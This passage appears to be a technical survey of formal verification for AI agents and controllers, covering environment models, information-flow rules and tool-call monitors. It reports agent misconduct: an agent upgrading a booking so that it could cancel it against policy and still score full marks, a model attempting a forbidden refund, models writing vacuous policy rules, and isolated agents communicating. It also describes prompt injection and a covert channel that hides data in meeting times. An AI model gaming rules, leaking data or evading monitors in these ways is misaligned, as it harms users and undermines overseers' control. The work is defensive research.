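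| 2 s | 102.8 ft | 100.1 ft |
| 3 s | 103.8 ft | 97.7 ft |

The official rule covers every choice the pilot can make, so the refutation is the result that matters. Even a proof for the second pilot wouldn't establish the official rule, because the worst acceleration at each second doesn't always produce the worst ten seconds. A different response now can change the network's advice later.

The treatment of time can matter just as much. The official problems combine continuous motion with a network that acts at fixed intervals, while immrax makes both continuous. To test CLIPPER, Akinwande and colleagues converted the problems to discrete steps with the method that the organisers recommend, which assumes that velocities and accelerations stay constant during each step. The verdicts differ:

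| Problem | Continuous motion, control at intervals | Continuous motion and control | Discrete steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | proof | fails | fails |
| TORA, tanh controller | proof | proof | fails |
| TORA, sigmoid controller | proof | proof | fails |
| Aeroplane | fails | no result | fails |

The start sets, goals and time steps match. In the TORA problem, a cart on a spring moves back and forth, and the network turns a small weight to influence its motion. The cart has to reach a certain range of positions and speeds within five seconds.

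The discrete version fails because its error grows with each step. If we plot the cart's velocity against its position and ignore the weight, the real cart moves in a circle, because a frictionless spring conserves energy. With half-second steps, the discrete approximation multiplies the circle's radius by $\sqrt{1+0.5^2} \approx 1.12$ each time, or by about 3 over ten steps. The discrete cart starts at a radius of about 0.9 and reaches about 2.7 by the tenth step, which is outside the goal because every point in the goal is within 0.92 of the centre.

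The weight can change the cart's velocity by at most 0.05 per step, which moves the cart by less than 0.9 in total, even with the growth. The cart also misses the goal at every earlier step, so no controller could satisfy the rule in this version. The failure therefore can't be explained by the difference in how the two descriptions of the sigmoid controller scale its output.

A discrete model can also err in the other direction. VerticalCAS checks the gap once a second, so it would miss an aircraft that came too close and moved away between checks.

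### A model for the office assistant

The office assistant has no equations of motion, so someone has to write its model from scratch. We can start with three quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $L(f)$ | the label on file $f$: 0 for public, 1 for internal, 2 for confidential |
| $C(a)$ | the highest label that everyone who receives mail at address $a$ may see |
| $m$ | the highest label of any text in the assistant's memory |

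The assistant has three tools:

1. Reading file $f$ changes $m$ to the larger of $m$ and $L(f)$.
2. Writing to file $f$ changes $L(f)$ to the larger of $L(f)$ and $m$.
3. The software permits a message to address $a$ only if $m \le C(a)$.

The safety rule is that nobody receives text with a label higher than they may see. The invariant also requires $m$ to be at least as high as the label of everything in the assistant's memory, and each $L(f)$ to be at least as high as the label of everything in the file. Reading and writing preserve these conditions because both take the larger value. Sending preserves the rule because the message can contain only what is in memory. The proof is complete, but it holds only for an office this simple.

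**Files and labels.** The proof only works if the labels are correct at the start. If someone saved a salary spreadsheet as "public", the first state already violates the invariant. The second tool rule is easy to forget. Without it, the assistant could read a confidential contract, save a summary in a new file marked "public", and end its session. The next day, with an empty memory, it could open the summary and email it to anyone. A proof that covers each session separately would still hold, but one that covers both sessions together would fail.

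**Recipients.** For a mailing list, $C(a)$ has to be the lowest clearance among the list's members. If the model treats the list as a single internal address, the proof that sending is safe fails for any list that includes an outside contractor, which is how the customer feedback summary leaked.

**Permissions.** If a supplier can open one of the company's shared folders, the assistant can send text outside the company by saving a file there. The proof covers only the recipients of messages, so it doesn't cover this case. Writing to a file needs a similar check on everyone who can open it.

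**Memory.** The value of $m$ has to cover everything the harness might show the model again, including summaries of old transcripts and notes saved between sessions. If the harness summarizes a long transcript and resets $m$ to zero, the induction fails at that step. Text that a colleague pastes into a message needs a label for the same reason.

**What tools change.** A tool contract must list everything the tool may change and state that the rest stays the same. A calendar program might notify all attendees whenever a meeting moves. If its contract lists only the new time, the proof doesn't cover the state that actually results, and the notification can reveal a private meeting title to people who shouldn't see it.

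The set of possible next states, $F(s,a)$, has to include the results of other people's actions, and the invariant has to hold after those actions. For example, an administrator might add a contractor to a mailing list after the software checks the list and before the message goes out. The mail server could prevent this by checking the list and sending the message as a single operation that nothing can interrupt. A colleague might also raise a file's label after the assistant has read it, which leaves $m$ too low unless the software updates $m$.

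**Untrusted text.** An attacker can put instructions in an email that the assistant will read. A proof under the unconstrained-agent assumption still holds, because it already covers any action the attacker could induce. But a low leak rate measured in ordinary runs can't be relied on under such an attack. Untrusted text also breaks proofs of rules that depend on claims in a text. For "pay an invoice only if a manager has approved it", the environment model has to record who wrote the approval. Otherwise, an approval written by the attacker would satisfy the rule.

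**Failures and delays.** A call can succeed, fail, or time out without the assistant learning whether it succeeded. If the model leaves out timeouts, a proof that each customer gets at most one refund is unreliable, because a payment may go through just before the connection drops and the assistant then pays again. Proofs of completion rules are unreliable too, because a proof that every attendee hears about a change may count a message that never arrived.

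**Irreversible effects.** The assistant can move a file back to its old folder, but it can't take back an email that a contractor has read. Some safety arguments rely on undoing a bad step after a monitor detects it. They need a proof that the system can always return to a safe state, and that proof fails if the environment model represents sending an email as reversible.

Even the complete model makes the assistant less useful. Since $m$ never falls during a session, the assistant can't email anyone outside once it has opened a confidential file. To send such an email, it needs a fresh session with an empty memory, or approval from a person with the authority to grant an exception.

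### Five kinds of environment model

This model is symbolic: it tracks a few facts and describes each tool with a contract. Engineers can also model much less of the world, or much more:

| Kind of model | What it can support | Main cost | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface only | proof that no forbidden call takes effect in a run of any length | a verified layer around every tool | an effect bypasses the layer |
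| Symbolic state with tool contracts | proof about sequences, such as reading and then sending | a contract for each tool, revised whenever the tool changes | a contract leaves out an effect, or a label is wrong |
| Fully specified decision process | the exact worst case or the exact probability of harm | every state, action and probability, so only small systems are practical | a number is wrong or a state is missing |
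| Chain learned from logs | an estimated probability of harm for the agent in the logs | many recorded runs | a new agent or an attacker changes the probabilities |
| Learned simulator | test results and examples of failures | little to build, but a language model has to run at every step | a false reply looks plausible, or an earlier change disappears |

An interface-only model describes the calls that the agent can make and what the surrounding software does with each. It makes very few assumptions about the world. Moon and Varshney list what their proof assumes to be correct: the safety policy, the link between events in the model and real effects, the proof checker and compiler, and a small piece of connecting code. The proof does not cover bugs in the operating system or the hardware. As an example of such a bug, they cite Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that let programs gain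 extra privileges and went unnoticed for almost ten years. The assumption that agents are isolated can also fail. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that supposedly isolated agents had communicated.

Some environment models combine a fixed symbolic format with a language model. The simulator in *MirrorGuard* (2026) uses the format to store the state of a computer, so a file stays in place until something deletes it. The language model predicts how each action changes that state, for instance whether opening a file triggers a virus warning, but nothing guarantees that its predictions are correct.

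A fully specified decision process gives the most precise results. Baheri and Wei could calculate the exact worst case for their test grid because they had written down every probability in it. Bensalem and colleagues point out that shields, which block unsafe actions during a run, also require information about how the environment responds to each action, and that this information isn't available for the environments of language agents.

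### How faithful learned simulators are

Many companies have no formal model of their software but do have a language model that can imitate it. Researchers already train and test agents in such simulated environments, so the accuracy of the imitation matters.

In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models to predict a tool's reply and every change to the environment's state. They gave the models the complete state, the tool call, and the tool's code, which was enough information to work out the answer. The 400 calls came from 167 environments, and the researchers obtained the correct answers by running the code.

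| Type of call | Calls for which the predicted state was exactly right |
|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 99 to 100% |
| Makes one change | 36 to 72% |
| Makes five changes | 4% at most |
| All calls that change something | 10 to 23% |

The top row is less impressive than it looks, since a model that always predicted "no change" would score 100 per cent there. Many models did predict no change for calls that made five or more changes. But the test is strict, because a single wrong field counts as a failure and some fields contain clock times that nobody could predict from the code. The researchers also ran the models without a reasoning phase. Even so, a smaller model that they trained specially for the task also scored close to zero on calls that made five or more changes.

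Unnoticed errors are the worst kind for a safety test. On calls that made three or more changes, four of the models still gave exactly the right reply in 50 to 64 per cent of the cases where they predicted the wrong state. For example, a simulated mail server might reply "message sent" without recording that the contractor now has a copy, so a later check for leaks would find nothing.

Such errors add up over a whole run. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested agents on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. They let an agent play against a simulator, then replayed its actions in the real game. When the simulator was an ordinary prompted language model, agents completed 97 per cent of the tasks in simulation, but the same actions completed only 3 per cent in the real game. A language model that improvises the environment tends to accept whatever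 action the agent tries.

Their own simulator did far better, with 88 per cent in simulation and 85 per cent in the real game. It builds a reference work from recorded runs, containing the original replies, general rules drawn from them, and links to the evidence. During a run, a language model looks up relevant entries and proposes a reply and a list of state changes. Ordinary software checks the changes against the rules and stores them. For example, deleting a file may produce no visible reply, but a later attempt to open it should give an error. The simulator treats anything missing from its stored state as unknown rather than absent.

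Simulators that run on code are usually more consistent than ones where a language model makes up the replies. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) concludes this about environments that store their state in a database. *MCP-Persona* (2026) tested code-based copies of all 14 of its tools from the office platform Lark against 50 recorded interactions, half of them failures. The copies scored about three times as high as a baseline on two measures of text similarity, mainly because the baseline gave generic error messages where the real server gives specific codes. The researchers reset the copies to the correct state before each comparison, so the test doesn't show whether errors build up.

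*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) tests simulators for two weaknesses in particular: failing to return an error when an agent attempts something impossible, such as writing to a read-only location, and losing track of earlier changes over a long run.

Accuracy over long runs is hard to predict from accuracy over short ones. *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (2026) calculates the chance of at least one error in an agent's predictions by assuming that errors at different steps are independent, which implies that reliability declines gradually as runs get longer. But *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) found that agents in three test environments kept track of the state reliably until they had slightly too many facts or dependencies to follow, and then suddenly lost it. The threshold differed between models. Ten good results at 20 steps may therefore be weak evidence of how accurate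 an agent will be at 40 steps.

A learned simulator is still useful for finding failures, because engineers can replay any suspicious run on the real software. Finding no failures in the simulator is weak evidence of safety.

### Turning a requirement into a rule

A perfect environment model doesn't help if the rule is wrong. Suppose a manager tells an AI assistant, "Don't send confidential files outside the company." An engineer could forbid outside emails with a confidential attachment, but the assistant might paste the text into the message instead. The engineer could forbid all outside email once the assistant has read a confidential file, but the assistant couldn't then send a signed contract to the other party. The manager probably wants an exception for people who already have the right to see the file, so the rule would need a list of those people.

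Formal notation adds its own traps. In temporal logic, a language for rules about sequences, $\mathbf{G}$ means "at this step and every later one". Here are two attempts at the stricter rule:

$$\mathbf{G}(\text{read} \rightarrow \mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{send}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbf{G}(\text{read} \rightarrow \neg\text{send}).$$

The first formula forbids sending at any time after reading, while the second forbids reading and sending at the same step. The assistant makes only one call per step, so every run satisfies the second formula, including the runs that leak, and a verifier would correctly report that the formula holds.

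Language models often make mistakes of this kind. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safety for language agents. In one benchmark they cite, models translate descriptions of planning tasks into PDDL, a formal planning language. GPT-4o wrote valid PDDL 96.1 per cent of the time, but only 24.8 per cent of its translations had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2 per cent.

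These figures come from one benchmark and old models, and the texts describe planning tasks, not safety rules. Current models may well do much better. However, the temporal logic studies in the review also find a gap between valid form and correct meaning. In those studies, the leading models write valid formulas more than 90 per cent of the time, but no study reports an error rate in meaning below 10 per cent for open-ended subjects.

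Some tools reduce the errors by asking the user about ambiguous wording or by splitting a long requirement into short ones. Neither method guarantees a correct translation. The field's results in general also call for caution. Dantas and colleagues give seven of its nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty, because each rests on one or two studies in narrow areas.

Engineers can catch the worst mistakes by testing the rule before they use it. It should reject a run that is clearly a leak and accept one that is clearly fine. The second formula above fails the first test. Moon and Varshney use language models to write their specifications, and they automatically reject any that hold for trivial reasons or don't distinguish good behaviour from bad. They also limit the information the models get while writing the safety properties, so that the models can't produce a rule that is true by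 definition.

Rules written by experts need the same tests. The VerticalCAS rule is meant to keep an aircraft out of the near mid-air collision zone, which extends 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. But the formal version checks only the vertical gap, over a period that ends 15 seconds before the two aircraft would meet. An aircraft can therefore break the rule and still pass at a safe distance.

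The competition's description also gives one instruction as "climb at least 1500 ft/s", which is faster than sound; the intended unit is feet per minute. In a model that used this figure, the pilot could never reach the required speed and would keep accelerating for as long as the instruction lasted.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes basing AI safety on models and rules like these. Its framework has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

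A proof covers every situation in the environment model, whereas a highly capable system might pass every test and still behave badly in a situation that nobody thought of. People can also inspect and dispute a written model line by line, which they can't do with billions of network weights. A small program can check a finished proof, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an untrusted AI system wrote it.

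The world model is the difficult part, because nobody has equations for how a colleague will react to an email, let alone for how a society will react to a new technology. If the model allows people to do anything, the proof fails, because almost any action by the AI system might lead to harm. Restricting the model to what people normally do may let the proof succeed, but it then won't cover the unusual reactions that matter most.

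Physical systems have the same problem in a milder form. A car that stops in time on a dry road can hit the obstacle on a wet one, and a pilot who responds slightly too gently can lose five feet of separation.

Errors in the model are also unlikely to be harmless, because a system that searches for plans with a valid proof will tend to find those for which the model is too optimistic. Those plans are the easiest to prove safe. The agents in ALFWorld benefited similarly when the simulator accepted nearly everything they tried.

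Defenders of the approach have several answers. One is to choose rules that don't depend on how people react. To prove that no confidential text leaves the company, we need to know who receives each message but not what they do with it. Moon and Varshney argue that such rules cover many of the most serious failures, such as unauthorised network access, irreversible payments, deleted files and tampering with monitoring systems. In each case the agent has to act through an interface that engineers can describe exactly. Such rules don't help with lies or manipulation, where the harm depends on what the text means to the reader.

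A model can also be cautious without being accurate. For example, Prebet and colleagues' proof about following another car allows for the car in front braking as hard as possible, so it doesn't depend on predicting the driver. This approach works when an agent can guard against the worst case and still do its task. A car can keep a longer distance, but an assistant that assumes every colleague will leak every message can't send any.

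A third answer is to check the assumptions while the system runs. Bensalem and colleagues want each guarantee to apply only within a certified operating domain, which they describe in five dimensions: the physical surroundings, what the sensors can detect, circumstances such as the time of day, who has authorised what, and social norms such as privacy. In their example, a hospital robot has to visit three patients, but one patient's room is closed for a clinical procedure. The software blocks that visit and allows the other two. If conditions get worse, the software can limit the robot's tools, require more frequent checks, or hand control to a person.

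Such checks can detect only the changes that someone thought to include, and the software has to determine from imperfect sensors whether it is still inside the domain. Bensalem and colleagues list gradual changes in the environment as an unsolved problem.

By 2026, the most visible progress is in writing the proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues had identified the enormous manual effort this takes as an obstacle. Moon and Varshney's system uses language models to write the specification, the model of the software and the proof for PocketFlow, a small agent framework. An automatic checker then verifies the result. Dantas and colleagues report that another tool, DafnyPro, produces correct proofs for 86 per cent of the problems in a standard benchmark, 16 percentage points more than the previous best.

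World models and specifications have advanced less. Dantas and colleagues found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's whole task. Their first search missed ten relevant papers, which they found when they repeated it in September 2026. Moon and Varshney's proof, which isn't among the 38 studies either, does cover whole runs, but only for rules about what crosses the interface.

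## Enforcing rules where the agent calls its tools

The office assistant can affect the world only by calling a tool, so engineers can check its calls instead of its transcripts. They make the unconstrained-agent assumption, that the model may request anything, and prove that the software between the model and its tools never lets a forbidden effect through. The proof covers runs of any length and gives the strongest outcome guarantee now available for language agents.

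### One bit and one check

Suppose the assistant must never email anyone outside the company after it has read a confidential file. Nobody can tell from an email alone whether it breaks this rule, because that depends on what the assistant did earlier. The software can enforce the rule one call at a time if it stores a bit, $r$, which starts at 0, changes to 1 when the assistant reads a confidential file, and never changes back.

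| Proposed call | When $r = 0$ | When $r = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Read an ordinary file | allow | allow |
| Read a confidential file | set $r$ to 1, then allow | allow |
| Email someone inside the company | allow | allow |
| Email someone outside the company | allow | block |

The proof uses the invariant rule, with an invariant made up of two statements:

1. If the assistant has read a confidential file, then $r = 1$.
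2. The assistant has not emailed an outsider after reading a confidential file.

At the start the assistant has done nothing, so both statements are true. Suppose they are true after $t$ steps, and consider the next call:

- **A confidential file.** The software sets $r$ to 1, which keeps the first statement true. No email goes out, so the second stays true as well.
- **An email to an outsider.** The software lets it through only if $r = 0$. By the first statement, the assistant has then read no confidential file, so the email can't come after one. If $r = 1$, the software blocks the call and nothing changes.
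- **Any other call.** It reads no confidential file, emails no outsider and leaves $r$ alone.

Both statements are therefore true after $t+1$ steps, and so throughout the run.

In the customer feedback example, opening the customer records sets $r$ to 1. The mailing list includes a contractor, so it counts as an outside address, and the software blocks the email. This works only if the environment model supplies correct file labels and an up-to-date list of recipients.

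The check also has to work when an agent issues calls in parallel, as many do. If the software approves an outside email while $r$ is 0, and then carries out a confidential read before the email leaves, the run breaks the rule even though both calls passed the check. The software can prevent this by finishing each call before it checks the next. A similar problem arises when several assistants work together. If one reads a contract and passes its notes to another whose bit is still 0, the second can email the notes to anyone. To prevent this, the assistants need to share one bit or send the bit along with the text.

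### Which rules a check can enforce

The computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out the limits of this approach in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). He considered monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program when its next step would break a rule. Such a monitor can enforce a rule only under three conditions:

1. Whether a run breaks the rule depends on that run alone, and not on a comparison with other runs.
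2. Every violation is visible after a finite number of steps.
3. Nothing that happens later can repair a violation.

These conditions describe a safety rule. Schneider represented the monitors as *security automata*. A security automaton has a set of states and, for each state, a list of the allowed steps and the state each one leads to. If the program's next step isn't on the list, the monitor stops the program. The table for the assistant is a security automaton with two states, except that it blocks one call instead of ending the run. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file.

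A monitor can't enforce some rules that meet all three conditions, because it must also be able to see and prevent the relevant events. For example, "Reply to every customer within an hour" is a safety rule, since a run breaks it at a definite moment. But the assistant breaks it by doing nothing, and a monitor that can only block calls can't make it reply.

| Rule for the assistant | Can blocking calls enforce it? | Why |
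|---|---|---|
| Open only files in the project folder | yes | the call contains the path |
| Send at most 20 outside emails a day | yes | a counter is enough |
| Send no outside email after reading a confidential file | yes | one bit is enough |
| Tell every attendee when a meeting moves | no | the software can refuse other calls, but can't write the email |
| Finish the task | no | an unfinished run might still succeed |
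| Write only true statements | no | the recorded events don't show whether a sentence is true |
| Never hide confidential information in a permitted message | no | the same message could be innocent |

The last rule is the hardest to work around. Suppose the company lets its assistant arrange meetings with outsiders even after it has read confidential files. The assistant could propose nine o'clock if a planned takeover is going ahead and ten o'clock if it isn't. Either message is harmless in itself. Detecting the leak requires knowing what the assistant would have written if the file's contents had been different, which means comparing two runs. Schneider points out that this is why rules about the flow of information fail his first condition.

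The one-bit rule avoids the problem by blocking all outside email, whatever it contains. Even then, an outsider who notices that the assistant has stopped replying may guess that it has read something confidential.

### From a table to a working program

The one-bit proof covers a table with four rows, but the assistant runs on a program that may have thousands of lines. If a bug in that program resets $r$ to 0, the assistant is unsafe even though the table is still safe. Moon and Varshney connect the table and the program with a *refinement proof*, which shows that the program can do only what a simpler, safe model allows. They call the whole approach containment verification.

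Let $s$ be the state before a step, $a$ the action that the model requests, $e$ the effect that the software lets through, and $s'$ the state afterwards. If the software blocks the action, $e$ stands for "no effect". The safety policy is a condition $\Pi(s, a, e, s')$ on one step. For the assistant, it has three parts:

- If $r = 1$ in $s$, then $e$ is not an outside email.
- If $e$ is the reading of a confidential file, then $r = 1$ in $s'$.
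- If $r = 1$ in $s$, then $r = 1$ in $s'$.

The theorem requires proofs of four facts:

1. Every step of the simple model satisfies the policy, whatever sequence of actions the AI chooses.
2. The program and the simple model start in matching states.
3. Whenever the two are in matching states and the program takes a step, the simple model can take a step with the same action and a matching effect, and the two end in matching states again.
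4. If the simple model's step satisfies the policy, so does the program's.

Every step of every run of the program therefore satisfies the policy. For any run of the program, the second and third facts let us build a run of the simple model that uses the same actions. The simple run is safe by the first fact, so the program's run is safe by the fourth. The third fact would not hold for a program that reset the bit, because the simple model has no step that takes $r$ from 1 to 0.

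Moon and Varshney wrote these proofs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. They express the unconstrained-agent assumption as a function with no body, which may return any value of the type `Action`.

They applied the method to PocketFlow, whose agents can take four types of action in this version. The policy lets an agent read files only inside its workspace, call only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a set number of steps. The rules about files and tools concern one action at a time, and the limit on steps needs a counter. The theorem also covers rules that link one kind of action to an earlier one, as the assistant's rule does, but this policy has none. The language models that wrote the proofs used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens per attempt. Dafny then checked each path through the program in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

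A deployed system can still fail if the policy doesn't express what its authors meant or if an effect bypasses the interface, and Dafny doesn't detect either problem.

In one of Moon and Varshney's tests, language models had to fill in a template for the safety policy, but the template had no field for the example program's important effects. When the models could see the program's code, they left the closest field empty. The rule about that field was then true only because the program never recorded anything there, yet the result passed all the automatic checks for empty rules. Likewise, if the assistant's software never set $r$, every run would satisfy "no outside email while $r = 1$", including the runs that leak. When Moon and Varshney hid the code, the models used the existing field to represent the missing effect, and the rule was no longer empty.

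Complete mediation is easy to lose as a system grows. If an engineer gives the assistant a permitted tool that runs any shell command, the assistant can send email without calling the email tool. The guarantee is then only as strong as the limits that the shell tool enforces. Moon and Varshney conclude that safety depends on how narrow an interface the developers choose. Their formal model leaves out concurrency, so it doesn't cover the problem of parallel calls.

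### What ToolGate's induction proves

*ToolGate* also proves a property of whole runs by induction, but the property is much weaker than it sounds. Write $S$ for the software's record of trusted facts, and $P$ and $Q$ for a tool's precondition and postcondition. Let $A$ be the condition for accepting a result, which is that $Q$ holds and the format is correct. Step $k$ is "safe" if

$$P_k \wedge A_k \;\Rightarrow\; Q_k \wedge \big(S_{k+1} = \text{the updated record}\big),$$

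and a run is safe if all of its steps are.

$A_k$ includes $Q_k$, and the software updates the record exactly when $A_k$ holds. So the formula is true of every step, whatever the tools do or the contracts specify. If the software rejects a result, the left-hand side is false and the step counts as safe, even if the tool has deleted a folder. This kind of safety follows from the definitions, so proving it doesn't require induction.

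The induction does show that an invariant of the record holds throughout the run if every accepted update preserves it. *ToolGate*'s example invariants are modest. They require that each fact has the right type, that no fact appears under two values, and that everything in the record comes from a verified result. An engineer could choose a more useful invariant by storing the assistant's bit $r$ in the record, having the file-reading tool set it, and making $r = 0$ a precondition of outside email. The induction would then prove that the record never shows an outside email after a confidential read.

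A guarantee about the record extends to what actually happens only if the contracts accurately describe the real tools. The file-reading tool must set the bit for every confidential file, and the internal email tool must never deliver to an outsider. The software can't establish either fact by checking results, because a mail server can return a correctly formatted confirmation after sending a copy to the wrong person.

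The published procedure has two further gaps for anyone who wants to use it for safety:

- **Retries.** If a result fails its postcondition, the software tries another tool. In *ToolGate*'s own example, a weather service leaves out the humidity, so the software asks a different service. If a mail tool sent the message but left a field out of its confirmation, the same procedure could send the message again through another tool.
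- **Arguments.** The procedure checks a tool's precondition before it chooses the arguments for the call. A precondition therefore can't depend on who will receive an email, unless internal and outside email are separate tools. The implementation may be stricter than this, because the reported precondition failures include invented file names.

*ToolGate*'s experiments measure how many tasks the agent completes, not how much harm it does. On MCP-Universe, a benchmark that uses real online services, the software rejected 29.4 per cent of calls. Most of the rejected calls had invalid arguments or returned empty or unsuitable results. Only 4.1 per cent of all calls failed because the agent had skipped a necessary earlier step, the kind of error that a rule about sequences is meant to catch.

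### Rules about the order of calls

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that keeps a list of every tool call so far and checks each new call against rules about the sequence of calls. Under one rule for a shop's customer service agent, the agent can look up an order only if it has already successfully identified the customer by email and the order belongs to that customer. Storing only whether the customer has been identified would not be enough, because an identified customer could ask for someone else's order.

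Agent-C translates the rules and the list of calls into logic. Before each call, it uses an automatic solver to check whether any continuation of the run, starting with this call, could satisfy all the rules. If the solver doesn't confirm that such a continuation exists, even if only because it ran out of time, Agent-C discards the call and the language model tries again.

This test is exact for rules about what must come first, but weaker for rules about what must come later. Under the rule "after opening a file, close it", a run that has opened a file always passes, because the agent could still close it. If the model stops without closing the file, Agent-C marks the end of the run as an error. Kamath and colleagues' theorem covers only runs that end without such an error, so Agent-C can detect that a required later step is missing but can't prevent the omission. The solver also checks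 only that closing the file is logically possible, not whether the real tool for closing files will work.

The theorem is an outcome guarantee because it concerns the recorded calls of a whole run. It assumes that no other process changes the tools' data during the run. This is a strong assumption in a busy office, where colleagues edit files and mailing lists all day.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. One scripted customer demands a refund to a PayPal account for an order paid by credit card. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund even though its instructions forbade it. With Agent-C, it refused and passed the case to a person. The researchers also wrote 17 adversarial tasks for each business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful goal in 29 per cent of the shop tasks without Agent-C and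 in none with it. With Agent-C, all five models followed every rule in every test.

AgentSpec, an earlier system, has simpler rules, each consisting of a triggering event, a condition to test and what to do if the test fails. According to Kamath and colleagues, these rules can't refer to data held by the tools, such as who owns an order. They translated the same policies into AgentSpec's format and ran three small open-weight models on the ordinary tasks. The agents broke no rule in 65 to 86 per cent of tasks with AgentSpec, compared with 23 to 38 per cent without it. A monitor may enforce all its rules and still miss many policy violations if its rule language can't express the whole policy.

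### Proofs about plans

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) verifies the agent's plan before any of it runs. The language model writes the plan as a small program with branches, such as "look up the booking; if it is less than 24 hours old, cancel it; otherwise refuse". Dafny then checks that every path through the plan satisfies the tools' preconditions, never gets stuck and follows all the policy rules. If the check fails, the model receives the error and has up to eight attempts to repair the plan. Because the whole plan is available in advance, Dafny can also check that it includes required later steps, such as reading a file back after writing it.

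This is a guarantee about a plan, and by default the agent can depart from its plan. He and colleagues measured how much this matters on 50 airline tasks:

| Version | Violations with GPT-5.4-mini | Violations with Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 13 | 27 |
| Verified plan | 10 | 24 |
| Verified plan with reusable parts | 12 | 22 |
| The same, with a monitor on every call | 0 | 0 |

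Verification alone made little difference. In a related test with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed verification, so most of the remaining violations probably occurred when the model did not follow its plan. The monitor, which checks each call against the history of the run much as Agent-C does, eliminated the remaining violations.

Soteria also has a strict mode in which the software permits only the next calls in a fully verified plan. The proof about the plan then also covers the run, provided that the tool contracts are true. However, the agent is less flexible in this mode. If a customer asks to cancel one booking and look up another, and the plan includes only the cancellation, the software blocks the lookup even though it is harmless.

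He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks and found no violations of their 98 rules. This is expected because the monitor blocks calls that break the same rules the researchers use for scoring. The researchers also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. The test therefore shows that the monitor works, but not that the rules are right.

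One of their examples shows how an agent can follow a rule and still defeat its purpose. A customer asked an unguarded agent to cancel bookings that the airline's policy did not allow it to cancel. The agent upgraded one of them to business class, which can be cancelled, and then cancelled it. The run received full marks on the benchmark. Soteria would have stopped this run, because the agent never checked whether any of the flights had already departed. But the published rule on eligibility is satisfied if any earlier lookup showed a business-class booking. An agent that checked the flights, upgraded the booking, looked it up again and then cancelled it would satisfy both cancellation rules.

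### Proofs about the checker

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) proves something narrower. A language model turns a written security request into a Python function that runs before each action and allows or denies it, and into a formal description of what the function should do. A verifier called Nagini then proves that the function matches the description.

However, another language model extracts the function's inputs from the agent's text during the run. For the assistant, Nagini could prove that the function returns "deny" whenever `confidential` is true and the recipient is an outsider, but a language model would still decide whether `confidential` is true. The proof covers single decisions of the function and doesn't establish that the inputs to any call are accurate.

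On Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents, attacks succeeded 51.9 per cent of the time against an undefended agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They never succeeded when the agent was protected by VeriGuard, which checks actions with a formally verified function. But they also never succeeded when the researchers asked a language model whether each action complied with the policy, so the proof wasn't needed to stop them. The agent did complete more of its legitimate tasks with VeriGuard, 63.3 per cent compared with 40.2 per cent with the language model check. On a test of access rules for web agents, VeriGuard's verdicts were right between 95.1 and 97.2 per cent of the time, depending on the model. A verified function can still give the wrong answer if its inputs are wrong or if the formal description doesn't match the request.

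### Following the data

If the system uses a single bit to record whether the assistant has read confidential data, then once the assistant opens a contract, it can't send an outsider anything, even the company's opening hours. Tracking where each piece of data came from is more precise.

CaMeL enforces rules on tool calls with two language models and an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. One model sees only the user's request and writes a program of tool calls. The other reads untrusted text, such as emails and web pages, but can't call tools. The interpreter runs the program, tracks the source of every value, and checks each call against a policy. Suppose the user asks for a summary of some meeting notes to be sent to a colleague, and an attacker has hidden instructions in the notes. The attacker can spoil the summary but can't add a tool call, because the first model has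 already written the program. If the program takes the colleague's address from the notes, the interpreter records that source, and a policy can forbid emails to addresses from untrusted sources.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL is much more secure on AgentDojo than several defences that filter tools or mark untrusted text in the prompt, and that it loses relatively few completed tasks. CaMeL's guarantee applies to each call, given the history of the data in it. But data can influence a call without appearing in it. If a program emails a supplier only when a contract contains a certain clause, the supplier can infer from the email that the clause is there, even if every word of the email is public. To cover this case, a policy has to take into account what each decision depended on as well as what each message contains.

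Soteria's plan checker tracks data more simply. One rule requires the refund amount to come from an earlier lookup of the booking. The checker tests only whether the amount depends on the lookup, so a plan that refunds ten times the looked-up price would also satisfy the rule.

### What the checks cost

The following table compares how many tasks agents completed with and without these checks. For Agent-C, Soteria and AgentSpec, a task counts as completed only if the agent broke no rule. The AgentSpec figures come from He and colleagues' tests. The *ToolGate* figures compare the full system with a version without contracts.

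| System | Guarantee covers | Test and model | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolGate | the software's record | MCP-Universe, GPT-5.2 | 37.6% | 57.0% |
| VeriGuard | the checking function | Agent Security Bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.1% | 63.3% |
| Agent-C | recorded calls in a run | shop, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| | | airline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| AgentSpec | each call, within its rule language | airline, Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.0% | 56.0% |
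| | | shop, Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.5% | 37.7% |
| Soteria | the plan, and recorded calls in a run | airline, Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| | | shop, Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.5% | 90.4% |
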